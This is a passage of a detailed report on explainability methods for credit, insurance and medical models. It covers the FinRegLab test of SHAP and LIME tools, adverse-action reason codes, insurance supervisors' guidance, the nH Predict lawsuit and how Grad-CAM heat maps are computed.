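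Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) presents such models as explainable by design, with no approximation needed. The constraints prevent some absurd advice. McBurnett and colleagues show an unconstrained network in which owing more overdue debt improves the score. But the constraints don't determine how to divide the effect of an interaction between two features. The earlier model, which used utilisation and a late payment, was also monotonic, and its leading reason still changed when the reference point changed.

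In one of two published comparisons, McBurnett and colleagues used a simple regression to explain a NeuroDecision model with 30 features. The regression's reason codes differed from the model's own, in content or order, for 95% of consumers. The scores were also often far apart. For people with a NeuroDecision score of 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. This is good evidence against explaining one model with another, at least when the second is much simpler.

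In the second comparison, McBurnett and colleagues found that 99.79% of the reason codes from an unconstrained network differed from NeuroDecision's. This result is less informative because the two models were separate and made different predictions, so their reasons ought to differ, and each list could be faithful to its own model. A change in order also counted as a mismatch. Equifax requires readers to fill in a form to see its white paper on this subject, *comparing scores and reason codes in credit scoring systems*.

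Equifax's accuracy results fit the earlier evidence that monotonic constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly. On data from a European lender, NeuroDecision and an unconstrained XGBoost model both had an AUC of about 71%. Equifax also says that NeuroDecision has outperformed unconstrained networks on later data in every comparison it has run, but its paper shows a chart from only one.

Model-monitoring platforms need methods that work on models they didn't build, so those methods can't depend on a special kind of network. One such platform, Fiddler, also took part in the FinRegLab study, where its results are anonymous too. Shanklin and colleagues chose not to analyse tools proposed by Fiddler and several others because the available descriptions gave less detail about how the tools work. A bank that wants to check the reasons Fiddler produces would probably have to ask the company for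 more information or run its own tests.

### A bank's procedure and the law

Shanklin and colleagues instead analysed the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with a single approved profile. It divides the difference between the two among the factors using Baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley calculation that fills in absent features from the approved profile. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons given to the applicant.

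There is good legal support for comparing an applicant with a profile close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and the first method in the commentary uses people who just passed as the comparison. Notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a profile, but their example uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

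The law gives much less guidance on interactions between factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries.

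Yet correcting either history or utilisation would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If the credit bureau had reported her utilisation wrongly, she would have no reason to check it from reading the letter. This is a serious problem because the notice is partly meant to help people find mistakes.

The lender could instead rank factors by how much the model's output changes when it corrects each one alone. That would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem would get any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using Shapley shares has to justify that choice, because the law neither requires it nor provides a better rule.

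The bank's procedure is mathematically guaranteed to select the letter that scores highest on one measure of faithfulness, so a high score on that measure would not be independent evidence that the letter is right.

### Whether applicants can use the letter

Congress expected applicants to learn something from these notices. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives "short residence in the area" as an example of a useful reason. An applicant can learn from that phrase what was wrong, but the commentary lets a lender write just "length of residence".

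Some reason codes are even less clear. One of Equifax's examples is "Percent of Accounts Credit Union", from which an applicant can't tell whether she should have more or fewer credit union accounts. Zest AI's list includes "Credit Limit Amount", which has the same problem. FICO's phrases usually include a direction, but some are confusing in other ways. For example, "Low # of collections >= $500 offset by low credit age" begins with something in the applicant's favour.

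The companies' published tests provide little evidence about whether people understand these phrases. McBurnett and colleagues assume that consumers will respond rationally to their reason codes, but they tested only models. Zest AI's replacement test also involves only the model. Blattner and colleagues tested whether tools could suggest changes that would get a refused applicant approved within a year. A tool could pass that test even if applicants misunderstood letters based on the reasons it supplied.

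A lender could measure comprehension by showing its letters to people and asking what they think went wrong, what they would do next, and whether they would notice an error in their credit file. It could also make many letters clearer without waiting for the results, because the commentary does not forbid the wording "credit utilisation too high".

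## What an independent test of lending tools found

Most published tests of commercial explainability tools come from the companies that sell them. An important exception is the FinRegLab study, which Blattner and Spiess, both then at Stanford's business school, ran with FinRegLab. They published the latest version in July 2023. Zest AI, Fiddler, Arthur, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI and Stratyfy took part, but the researchers designed and scored the tests themselves. Funding came from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment fund Flourish Ventures. JPMorgan is a large lender and might gain if regulators came to trust these tools, but many of the results are unflattering to the tools.

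The study's first results date from 2022, and its credit records end in 2017. The vendors have presumably changed their software since then, so the study is better evidence about methods than about any product on sale today. Readers also cannot use the results to rank vendors, because the results are anonymous and the labels change from one part of the study to the next.

### How the test worked

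Blattner and Spiess used a credit bureau's records on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained four models to predict whether an applicant would default on a card or go bankrupt within two years of getting the new card. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each. An XGBoost model and a larger neural network, which they call the complex models, used all 652.

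The complex models were more accurate, with AUCs of 87.1% for XGBoost and 86.0% for the larger network, against 82.0% for the regression and 80.2% for the small network. Some of this gap may come from the extra features rather than the more complex methods. Four of the companies also built their own models from the same data, with AUCs between 84.4% and 87.1%. One was an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints, so its AUC was at most 2.7 points below the highest.

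None of these models had gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would do before using one. Because the feature names were masked, the companies also could not use their knowledge of lending to spot an implausible result.

The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused. They randomly sampled 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model refused and asked each company to name the four features that contributed most to each refusal. Five companies did this, and the researchers added four open-source tools for comparison.

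Four of the nine tools, three of them commercial, ranked features by their raw SHAP values, so they listed the features that had raised the applicant's risk most. Two others used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect regardless of direction, so they could list a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. The remaining three used LIME.

### Whether the named features mattered

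Nobody knows the true reasons a complex model refuses a loan, so the researchers couldn't mark the tools' answers right or wrong. They could only compare the answers with each other and with features picked at random. They did this in two ways.

The nearest-neighbour test checks whether the model treats similar applicants differently. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to utilisation, late payments, a short credit history and recent inquiries. The tester finds another applicant with the closest values on those four features and checks whether the model refuses that person too. If the model accepts them, something other than those four features must have mattered.

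In the perturbation test, the tester changes the four named features in the refused applicant's own record, reruns the model and checks whether the predicted risk falls below 10%. The tester moves numerical features by one standard deviation in the direction the tool indicates would help, as long as they stay within the range seen in the data. The tester also flips yes-or-no features and switches features with several categories to another category at random. Some of those changes can hurt the applicant, but a second version of the test with only helpful changes gave similar results.

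| Features chosen by | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Applicants who crossed the threshold, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Applicants who crossed the threshold, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool should have a low share of accepted neighbours and a high share of applicants who cross the threshold. On the complex models, the raw SHAP tools were clearly the best on both tests, while LIME was only slightly better than choosing features at random. The study's text puts the share of accepted neighbours at 15–24% for the weaker tools, but its table gives 20–42% for LIME. Improving the features LIME selected raised the predicted risk by an average of one percentage point, which suggests that LIME often got the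 direction of an effect wrong.

The way a tool ranked its SHAP values also made a big difference. Based on the averages in the study's table, the model accepted roughly 19% of neighbours for the two tools that ignored direction, compared with 4% for those that used raw values. A lender could easily overlook this choice when setting up the software.

Each test covers a weakness in the other. People who match on four features will often match on related ones, so a tool could pass the nearest-neighbour test by naming a feature that the model never used. The perturbation test would catch this, because changing an unused feature doesn't affect the score. On the complex models, improving the features named by raw SHAP tools always lowered the predicted risk more than improving the features most closely correlated with them. For LIME, this was true in only 56% of comparisons.

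For the logistic regression, raw SHAP tools still did better on the nearest-neighbour test, but LIME did better on the perturbation test, where 16% of applicants crossed the threshold against 9%. This may be because LIME explains a model by fitting a linear one to it, and a logistic regression is already close to linear.

Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) cites the study as showing that no approach performed better than a Shapley-based one on either simple or complex models. This is true of the nearest-neighbour test, where the best SHAP tool had 3% of neighbours accepted on both kinds of model, but not of the perturbation test on the logistic regression, where the best LIME tool got 32% of applicants across the threshold and the best SHAP tool got 27%.

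### Commercial and open-source tools

Blattner and Spiess found no significant difference in performance between the commercial and open-source tools, which is consistent with most of the commercial tools being versions of free software. The choice of method mattered much more than the supplier. A bank may have other reasons to pay for a commercial platform, but the study gives it little reason to expect more faithful explanations.

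The companies' tools also did fairly well on the companies' own models. Improving the four named features moved between 11% and 38% of applicants across the threshold, depending on the model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13% for raw SHAP on the complex models, because some of the companies' models were much simpler. One used only 20 features, and each feature in a small model tends to have more influence on the score.

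### How often the tools gave the same reasons

Two tools can both pass these tests and still give the same applicant different reasons. For the same applicant, pairs of SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of their four features on the logistic regression and 1.3 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would probably appear as "late payments" in a letter. The researchers therefore grouped the features in several ways and counted again.

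| Features shared by a pair of SHAP tools, out of 4 | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact feature | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Same type of information (14 groups, such as utilisation) | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Same type of loan (4 groups, such as mortgages) | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Blattner and Spiess conclude that grouping removes most of the disagreement among the best tools on complex models. Their table supports this only when features are grouped by the four types of loan, where two tools will often match by chance. Grouping by the 14 types of information is closer to the reason codes on a real letter, but it raised the overlap between raw SHAP tools on the complex models only from 1.8 features to 2.25. The features these tools identified were related but far from interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

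Grouping also hides information that an applicant might need. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that when a tool scores several credit card features as one block, a high score for the block doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit.

The law doesn't require two tools to agree, but if a lender switched from one good tool to another, many refused applicants would get a noticeably different letter, even though the model hadn't changed.

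The same tool also produced different explanations for different models. When a raw SHAP tool listed four features each for XGBoost and the larger neural network, about 1.2 of the four matched on average. This is less worrying, because the two models may have learned different patterns.

### Why correcting the reasons rarely changed the decision

Even with the best tools, about 87% of refused applicants stayed refused after the four named features improved. The tools may still have named the right features.

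In an invented example, a model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default, compared with 6% for the average person. Four features add two percentage points each, and 80 others add 0.2 points each. A tool correctly names the four largest. Correcting those four would lower her risk to 22%, while correcting four of the others would lower it only to 29.2%. The named features have ten times the effect, but the lender would refuse her either way.

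The complex models in the study had hundreds of features, so four features could rarely account for most of a high score. Many of the 3,000 applicants also had a predicted risk far above the cutoff. Improving the features named by raw SHAP tools lowered predicted risk by an average of four percentage points, which is enough to bring someone at 13% under the cutoff but not someone at 40%.

The test also changed each feature separately, which rarely happens in real life. It might improve one of several measures of late payment in an applicant's file and leave the others as they were, whereas someone who started paying on time would gradually improve all of them. Blattner and Spiess think this is why the nearest-neighbour results look so much better than the perturbation results, since people who match on one measure of late payment are usually similar on the others.

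A letter that gives "late payments" as a reason refers to the whole group of measures, so correcting them together might help more than the 13% suggests. This was not tested, because the study covered only individual features. Zest AI's own replacement test covers grouped reasons, but it has the weaknesses described earlier and isn't independent.

### Finding a path to approval

The researchers also asked the companies what each of the 3,000 applicants could change to get approved within a year. US law doesn't require lenders to provide this information. They told the companies which features could change within 12 months, in which direction, and how much they typically change. They asked for about four changes per person if possible.

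Some companies started with the features that had the highest SHAP values and adjusted them by trial and error. One looked for a group of approved applicants that the refused person could most easily come to resemble. Two used automated counterfactual searches.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Proposed changes beyond anything seen in the data |
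|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

On the complex models, the tools mostly failed to produce advice that a person could follow. The most successful tool on XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful proposed four changes and got 7% approved. Even on the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but 52% of its changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year.

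The advice also differed from the reasons for refusal. On XGBoost, a company's path to approval typically had only one feature in common with the four reasons it had given the same applicant, and for 37% of applicants there was no overlap. Two companies' paths for the same person had nothing in common 88% of the time. These paths could all be valid, since there can be many ways to get approved. But a lender that wants to give advice shouldn't assume it can reuse the reasons from its refusal letters.

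These results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic because the researchers didn't tell the companies which features tend to move together. An applicant who pays down her cards lowers both her current utilisation and her average over the past year, so she may need fewer separate steps than the table suggests. But if she pays them down with a personal loan, her score may improve by less than the model predicts.

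### Explaining a disparity and reducing it

Lenders have traditionally dealt with racial disparities by finding the features that contribute most to them, then removing or changing those features. FinRegLab reports that a separate compliance team usually does this fairly late in a model's development. Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, but other laws still give many lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

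Blattner and Spiess asked the companies to name the ten features that contributed most to the gap in approval rates between Black and Hispanic applicants and non-Hispanic white applicants. The credit records didn't include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They measured the gap with the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority group's. Many firms treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value.

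Many of the tools were good at finding relevant features. When the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had similar values on a tool's top three features, the ratio for the XGBoost model rose by an average of 0.24. Doing the same with three random features raised it by 0.10. The weakest tools were the three that did not account for how much each feature mattered to the model. Two of them altered one feature at a time and recalculated the disparity, a method many lenders have used with older models.

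But removing the features that the tools identified as sources of the disparity helped little. Two companies recommended doing this for XGBoost. In the better case, the disparity shrank but the model became much less accurate. In the worst cases, the model became less accurate without becoming fairer. A likely explanation is that a model with hundreds of correlated features can learn much the same pattern from those that remain. Removing features worked somewhat better for the logistic regression, partly because the researchers had let that model replace them with others.

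Automated searches for alternative models did much better. One method, which the researchers built, trained the model for both accuracy and low disparity. Another also used a second model to detect disparities during training. A third tried many combinations of features and settings without using data on race, and left the lender to choose among the results. These methods typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.1 and reduced AUC by about 2.5 percentage points. No method was best for every model and every measure of fairness.

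At a more lenient cutoff of 20%, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of the majority group. The fairest alternative from each method approved 10, 11 and 20 percentage points more of the minority applicants. But the rate of false approvals, meaning loans to people who go on to default, also rose by 7, 8 and 16 points in that group. A default can do lasting damage to a borrower, so a higher approval rate can also harm some of the people it is meant to help.

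The improvements held up on a new sample with more minority applicants. Searches without data on race worked nearly as well, losing one or two more points of AUC for the same gain in fairness.

In a 2022 workshop paper on these results, Blattner and Spiess suggest that finding the causes of a disparity may be less useful for reducing it in machine-learning models than in older ones. A lender can apparently make a complex model fairer without first being able to explain it, but may still want the explanation, for instance to check whether a feature is standing in for race.

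### Tools for validators

The last part of the study covered model risk management. The companies named the ten features that mattered most to each model overall, and four of them also tried to explain why a model's behaviour changed on data from a different period. A validator needs a similar explanation when unemployment rises.

As with the refusals, only some tools clearly did better than random features. The better tools also identified features that accounted for much of the change in behaviour. Blattner and Spiess found no evidence that giving a tool a sample of the new data improved its answer. This is mildly encouraging for validators, who have to judge a model before they know what the next recession will look like. But the credit records covered 2009 to 2017, so the study couldn't test the tools on a shock like the pandemic.

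### Later tests

In 2023 Blattner and Spiess knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explainability tools under US lending rules. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* followed in December 2023. It is a policy analysis that discusses standards for evaluating explanation techniques and the problem of validating tools bought from vendors.

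Most of the more recent research has not tested the products lenders buy. Lin and Wang measured the stability of open-source SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues analysed a bank's published procedure mathematically, and noted that FinRegLab judged the disclosed reasons by different criteria.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tests commercial products, but they are general-purpose language models, including GPT-4-turbo. It uses data from the online lender LendingClub to check whether the language models can preserve a ranking of features from an established explanation method, or produce the same ranking without being given it. A high score would show that a language model's ranking matches that method's, but not that either ranking describes the credit model correctly.

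A lender can run the nearest-neighbour and perturbation tests on its own model and applicants, because both need only the model's scores and the tool's reasons. It would know the real names of the features, and it could test the grouped reasons it prints on its letters.

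## What insurers buy and what their supervisors ask

FinRegLab tested explainability tools on credit records, so its results are only a rough guide to how they would perform on car insurance premiums or injury claims. Insurers use models for both pricing and claims, which need different explanations. A pricing model applies one calculation to every customer, and a regulator can often inspect it before anyone pays. A claims decision concerns a single event and may depend on photographs, medical notes and somebody's judgement. An insurer can therefore explain its prices very clearly but still be almost unable to show a patient why their nursing home cover has ended.

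### Why insurers file simple pricing models

In most US states, car and home insurers have to file their rates with the state regulator. The regulator checks whether the rates are excessive, too low to cover claims, or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers have long based these filings on generalised linear models (GLMs), a family of regressions. In pricing, a GLM usually multiplies a base premium by a factor for each feature.

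Suppose the base premium is $400, a recent accident multiplies it by 1.5, and a sports car multiplies it by 1.25. A driver with both pays $750. The regulator can read the factors in a table, recalculate the premium by hand, and ask for the claims data behind the 1.5. They can also ask why an accident should predict future claims. An additive model works almost as well in a filing because the insurer can turn each of its curves into a list of factors, but a model with 500 boosted trees has no such list.

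Insurers can still use complex models indirectly. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, both suggest using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. For example, a complex model might show that young drivers of sports cars have more accidents than the separate factors for age and car predict. The actuary can then add a factor for that combination to the traditional generalized linear model (GLM), which the regulator can still read.

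The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) told EIOPA that GLMs offer "transparency and full explainability" and shouldn't face the same governance expectations as more complex models. Actuaries build GLMs, so they have an interest in how these models are governed, and "full" is too strong because a GLM is only as clear as its inputs. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) reports that insurers increasingly use AI to draw on unstructured information when they set premiums. Examiners can use a draft questionnaire from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to ask about 24 named types of data, including aerial imagery, voice analysis and risk scores.

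If a vendor's model rates a roof from an aerial photograph, and a poor rating multiplies the premium by 1.3, the insurer's generalized linear model shows the multiplier but not the reason for the poor rating. The insurer may not know the reason either. The IAIS's *2025 Global Insurance Market Report* lists a lack of explainability and dependence on outside suppliers among the risks of insurers' AI.

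A regulator can also find a model unfair even after reading every factor in it. EIOPA cites European Commission guidance on features that stand in for a customer's sex. Under that guidance, insurers may charge more for a bigger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not base car insurance prices on the driver's size or weight.

### What pricing software shows an actuary

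Akur8's software fits additive models largely automatically. An actuary can then compare each feature's curve with past claims. If the curve for age dips at 43 because a few drivers of that age happened to make unusually few claims one year, the actuary can smooth out the dip and check how much accuracy the model loses.

Earnix is better known for the next step, deciding what to charge once the insurer has estimated the cost of claims. Its software simulates how different prices would affect sales and profit. An explanation of the risk model can leave this step out. IAIS warns that insurers can use AI to exploit how much customers are willing to pay, or how likely they are to shop around at renewal. If two drivers have the same predicted claims and one pays $60 more because she rarely compares quotes, an attribution of the risk model will be identical for both. To explain her premium, the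 insurer has to explain the whole calculation.

### What "40% impact" means

The IAIS gives a sample explanation that an insurer could produce from SHAP values. It attributes a premium primarily to "your driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30% impact) and location (20% impact)". This is easy to read and more detailed than an American refusal letter has to be, but the driver can't tell from it whether her record raised or lowered her premium.

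SHAP values for a premium are amounts of money, which can be negative, and IAIS does not explain how to convert them into percentages. One obvious way is to ignore the signs and divide each amount by the total. The example of three invented drivers, each compared with an average premium of $600, shows what information this loses.

| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +$80 | −$80 | +$80 |
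| Vehicle type | +$60 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Location | +$40 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Everything else | +$20 | −$20 | +$20 |
| Premium | $800 | $400 | $600 |

All three would get exactly the same explanation. Driver B pays half as much as driver A, and driver C pays the average.

Driving history accounts for $80 of driver A's $800 premium, or 10%, so the 40% is not a share of the premium. The 40% also doesn't show what she would save with a clean record, and it depends on the reference point. The percentages add up to 90%, and the other 10% presumably belongs to smaller features that the insurer doesn't name.

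An insurer with a GLM can explain a premium better without SHAP. It could tell the driver with the $750 premium that the accident on her record multiplies the price by 1.5, and that she would otherwise pay $500. She would then know that the accident raised her premium and by how much, and she could dispute it if the accident wasn't hers.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat the IAIS example to illustrate what SHAP can do for consumers. They don't mention these problems, although they list misleading interpretations among the limits of such methods. In a footnote, IAIS cautions insurers to consider and document the tools' technical limitations.

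### What international and European supervisors accept

The application paper outlines how IAIS's existing Insurance Core Principles apply to AI, without creating new standards (IAIS, 2025). IAIS wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a model materially affects customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer that misunderstands its pricing model might undercharge a risky group and run short of money for claims.

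The IAIS accepts SHAP and LIME as ways to explain complex models. Where the risk is high or these tools don't explain the model well enough, it suggests insurers consider a simpler one. For some high-risk uses, it also wants insurers to regularly document the cause-and-effect relationships a model implies, so that managers and underwriters can challenge them. A list of percentages explaining the model's output for one driver wouldn't be enough.

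EIOPA addressed its opinion to national supervisors in August 2025. EIOPA (2025) explained in its announcement that the opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no requirements. The opinion excludes systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those used to price life and health insurance, so it matters most for car and home insurance and for claims.

EIOPA also permits LIME and SHAP, provided that insurers document and address the tools' assumptions and limitations. Customers who ask should get a plain account of how the AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive global explanation. EIOPA describes both tools as methods for local explanations, so an insurer that relies on them would need another way to explain the model as a whole to its supervisor.

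An annex to EIOPA's opinion lists, only as an illustration, records an insurer could keep for riskier systems. They include the code, the reasons for choosing one algorithm over another, any sacrifice of explainability, and the random seeds used in training. With the seeds, an auditor could rebuild the same model and check an old explanation against it. In August 2027 at the earliest, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors have applied it.

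Neither organisation sets a test for whether an explanation matches the model. An insurer could document that SHAP values depend on the reference point without checking whether a different one would change what it tells customers. EIOPA's requirement to "address" limitations gives a supervisor grounds to ask for that check. A supervisor could also run FinRegLab's perturbation test on premiums.

### What American states ask

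States regulate most insurance in the US, and the NAIC drafts texts that they can adopt. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC asks insurers to keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

The NAIC's questionnaire is meant to give examiners a way to find out what these programmes consist of. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting it in March 2026. In papers for an August meeting, the NAIC (2026) scheduled a final version for possible adoption at its autumn meeting.

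The August draft has little on explanations. Insurers describe their AI programme in either a narrative or a checklist. In the narrative, they must discuss how they ensure "explainability and transparency" in models that make or recommend decisions. The checklist has no equivalent question, although it covers the transparency of AI bought from vendors. A separate form on high-risk models has 15 items, including testing, known limitations and legal compliance, but none covers how the insurer explains an output. States can add their own questions, so an examiner could still ask for a sample explanation and the evidence behind it.

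The NAIC has also had trouble deciding how to treat GLMs. At a meeting in February, a participant asked why the NAIC had removed the definition of a GLM from the draft, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). By August the definition was back, and the draft described GLMs as a kind of machine learning. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC had widened the pilot's scope.

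In Europe, EIOPA cites Commission guidelines that exclude long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression from the legal definition of AI. The same pricing model might therefore count as AI in Wisconsin but not in France. EIOPA also points out that European insurance law requires proportionate governance of any mathematical model, whether or not it counts as AI, so the difference in definitions matters less.

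New York and Colorado have been more specific about what customers should learn. In a July 2024 circular, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers that if they use AI or outside consumer data, they should give detailed reasons, including the source of the information, when they refuse cover or charge someone more. An insurer can't excuse a vague reason by saying that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. A homeowner whose roof was rated badly from an aerial photograph should at least learn that the insurer relied on the photograph and who supplied it.

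Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms. Its detailed governance rules covered life insurers from November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must have a process for giving customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. Federal law also requires insurers to give the notice described earlier to anyone whose premium is higher because of a consumer report.

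### What a claimant learns

IAIS also has a sample explanation for claims, in which the insurer tells a customer that it flagged her claim because "the timing and nature of the incident" matched patterns that called for more checks. She can't tell from this whether the problem was, for example, that she bought the policy a week earlier or that the accident happened at night. Some of the vagueness may be deliberate, since IAIS accepts that insurers may have to keep details of their fraud detection secret. The explanation covers only the decision to check the claim further. If the insurer then refuses the claim, she needs to know which policy term and which facts it relied on.

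For high-risk uses, the IAIS wants insurers to explain the factors that determined the outcome of a claim or complaint. Customers should also be able to correct the data and ask for a person to step in.

Many claims tools assist with decisions rather than make them. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC in August 2026 that one common use was summarising claims for adjusters, the employees who assess them. Suppose a summary omits a doctor's letter and the adjuster refuses the claim. The adjuster may give sincere reasons, but the refusal wouldn't reveal the omission. Someone would have to compare the summary with the original file to find it. IAIS recommends event logs that record a system's meaningful activity, and wants supervisors and auditors to have access to them.

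When Imsirovic asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. Imsirovic had seen little documentation to support this, though AM Best has no formal process for collecting it. Imsirovic thought better evidence would be a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over an unexplained coverage decision concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient who has left hospital will need care by comparing her with past patients. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people.

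In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company relied on the nH Predict tool to cut off nursing home care against doctors' advice, and that it pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. They also alleged that employees refused to show patients and doctors the tool's reports because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

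The complaint put the tool's error rate at over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. Even if that share is right, it is a poor estimate of the error rate across all denials. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends partly on who or what made them. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had misused the tool.

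In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews over the same period. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

Federal rules don't expressly require a Medicare Advantage plan to disclose a model's prediction when it ends a patient's nursing home cover. The plan first sends a standard notice with the end date and instructions for appealing. Only a patient who appeals gets a detailed explanation, which must give the medical facts and the coverage rule that the plan applied.

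The NAIC's draft distinguishes tools that make decisions without human involvement, tools that suggest an answer, and tools that only provide information. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only provides information, while the families describe something much closer to automated decision-making. Records of how often staff approved care beyond the predicted date, and why, would be better evidence than either description.

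## Heat maps, risk scores and model cards in hospitals

Some of the predictive software that hospital doctors and nurses use explains individual outputs, with a heat map on a scan or a list of measurements beside a risk score. A vendor may also describe the model as a whole in a model card, a document covering the model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits.

### How software makes a heat map

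Most programs that read medical images use convolutional neural networks, which scan the image for patterns. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger structures, such as a hazy patch in a lung. For each pattern, the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where the network found the pattern and how strong the match was. A common design reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square.

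Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is probably the best-known way to turn these grids into a heat map. It calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would rise if each cell of a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients to get one weight for each feature map, adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr) \qquad\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

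Here *y* is the score for pneumonia, *A* is the value of feature map *k* in a given cell, and *Z* is the number of cells. The software then stretches the result over the original image and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

The averaging step can put the colour in the wrong place. Suppose a network has a single four-cell feature map for haze, and its score depends only on the haze in the lower right.

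| Cell | Haze found | Effect of haze here on the score | Heat map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average effect is 0.25, so Grad-CAM multiplies the haze in every cell by 0.25. The upper right cell comes out brightest, although it had no effect on the network's score. Draelos and Carin described this problem in 2020 and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead. The problem doesn't arise in networks that average each feature map over the whole image before scoring it, because every cell has the same effect. Many chest X-ray models work this way, but a hospital can't tell whether its product does without knowing the network's design.

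A detection box looks similar to a heat map on the screen but is produced differently. Developers collect images on which radiologists have drawn boxes around lesions and train the model to draw the same boxes. The box is part of the model's output, so a tester can count how often it misses. For a heat map, developers usually train the network only to give the right diagnosis for the whole image, and the software computes the map afterwards. The map can therefore miss the lesion even when the diagnosis is correct. A detection box shows the predicted location of the lesion but doesn't explain the prediction.

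### What approved imaging products offer

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) reviewed the public summaries of AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared to help clinicians interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products.

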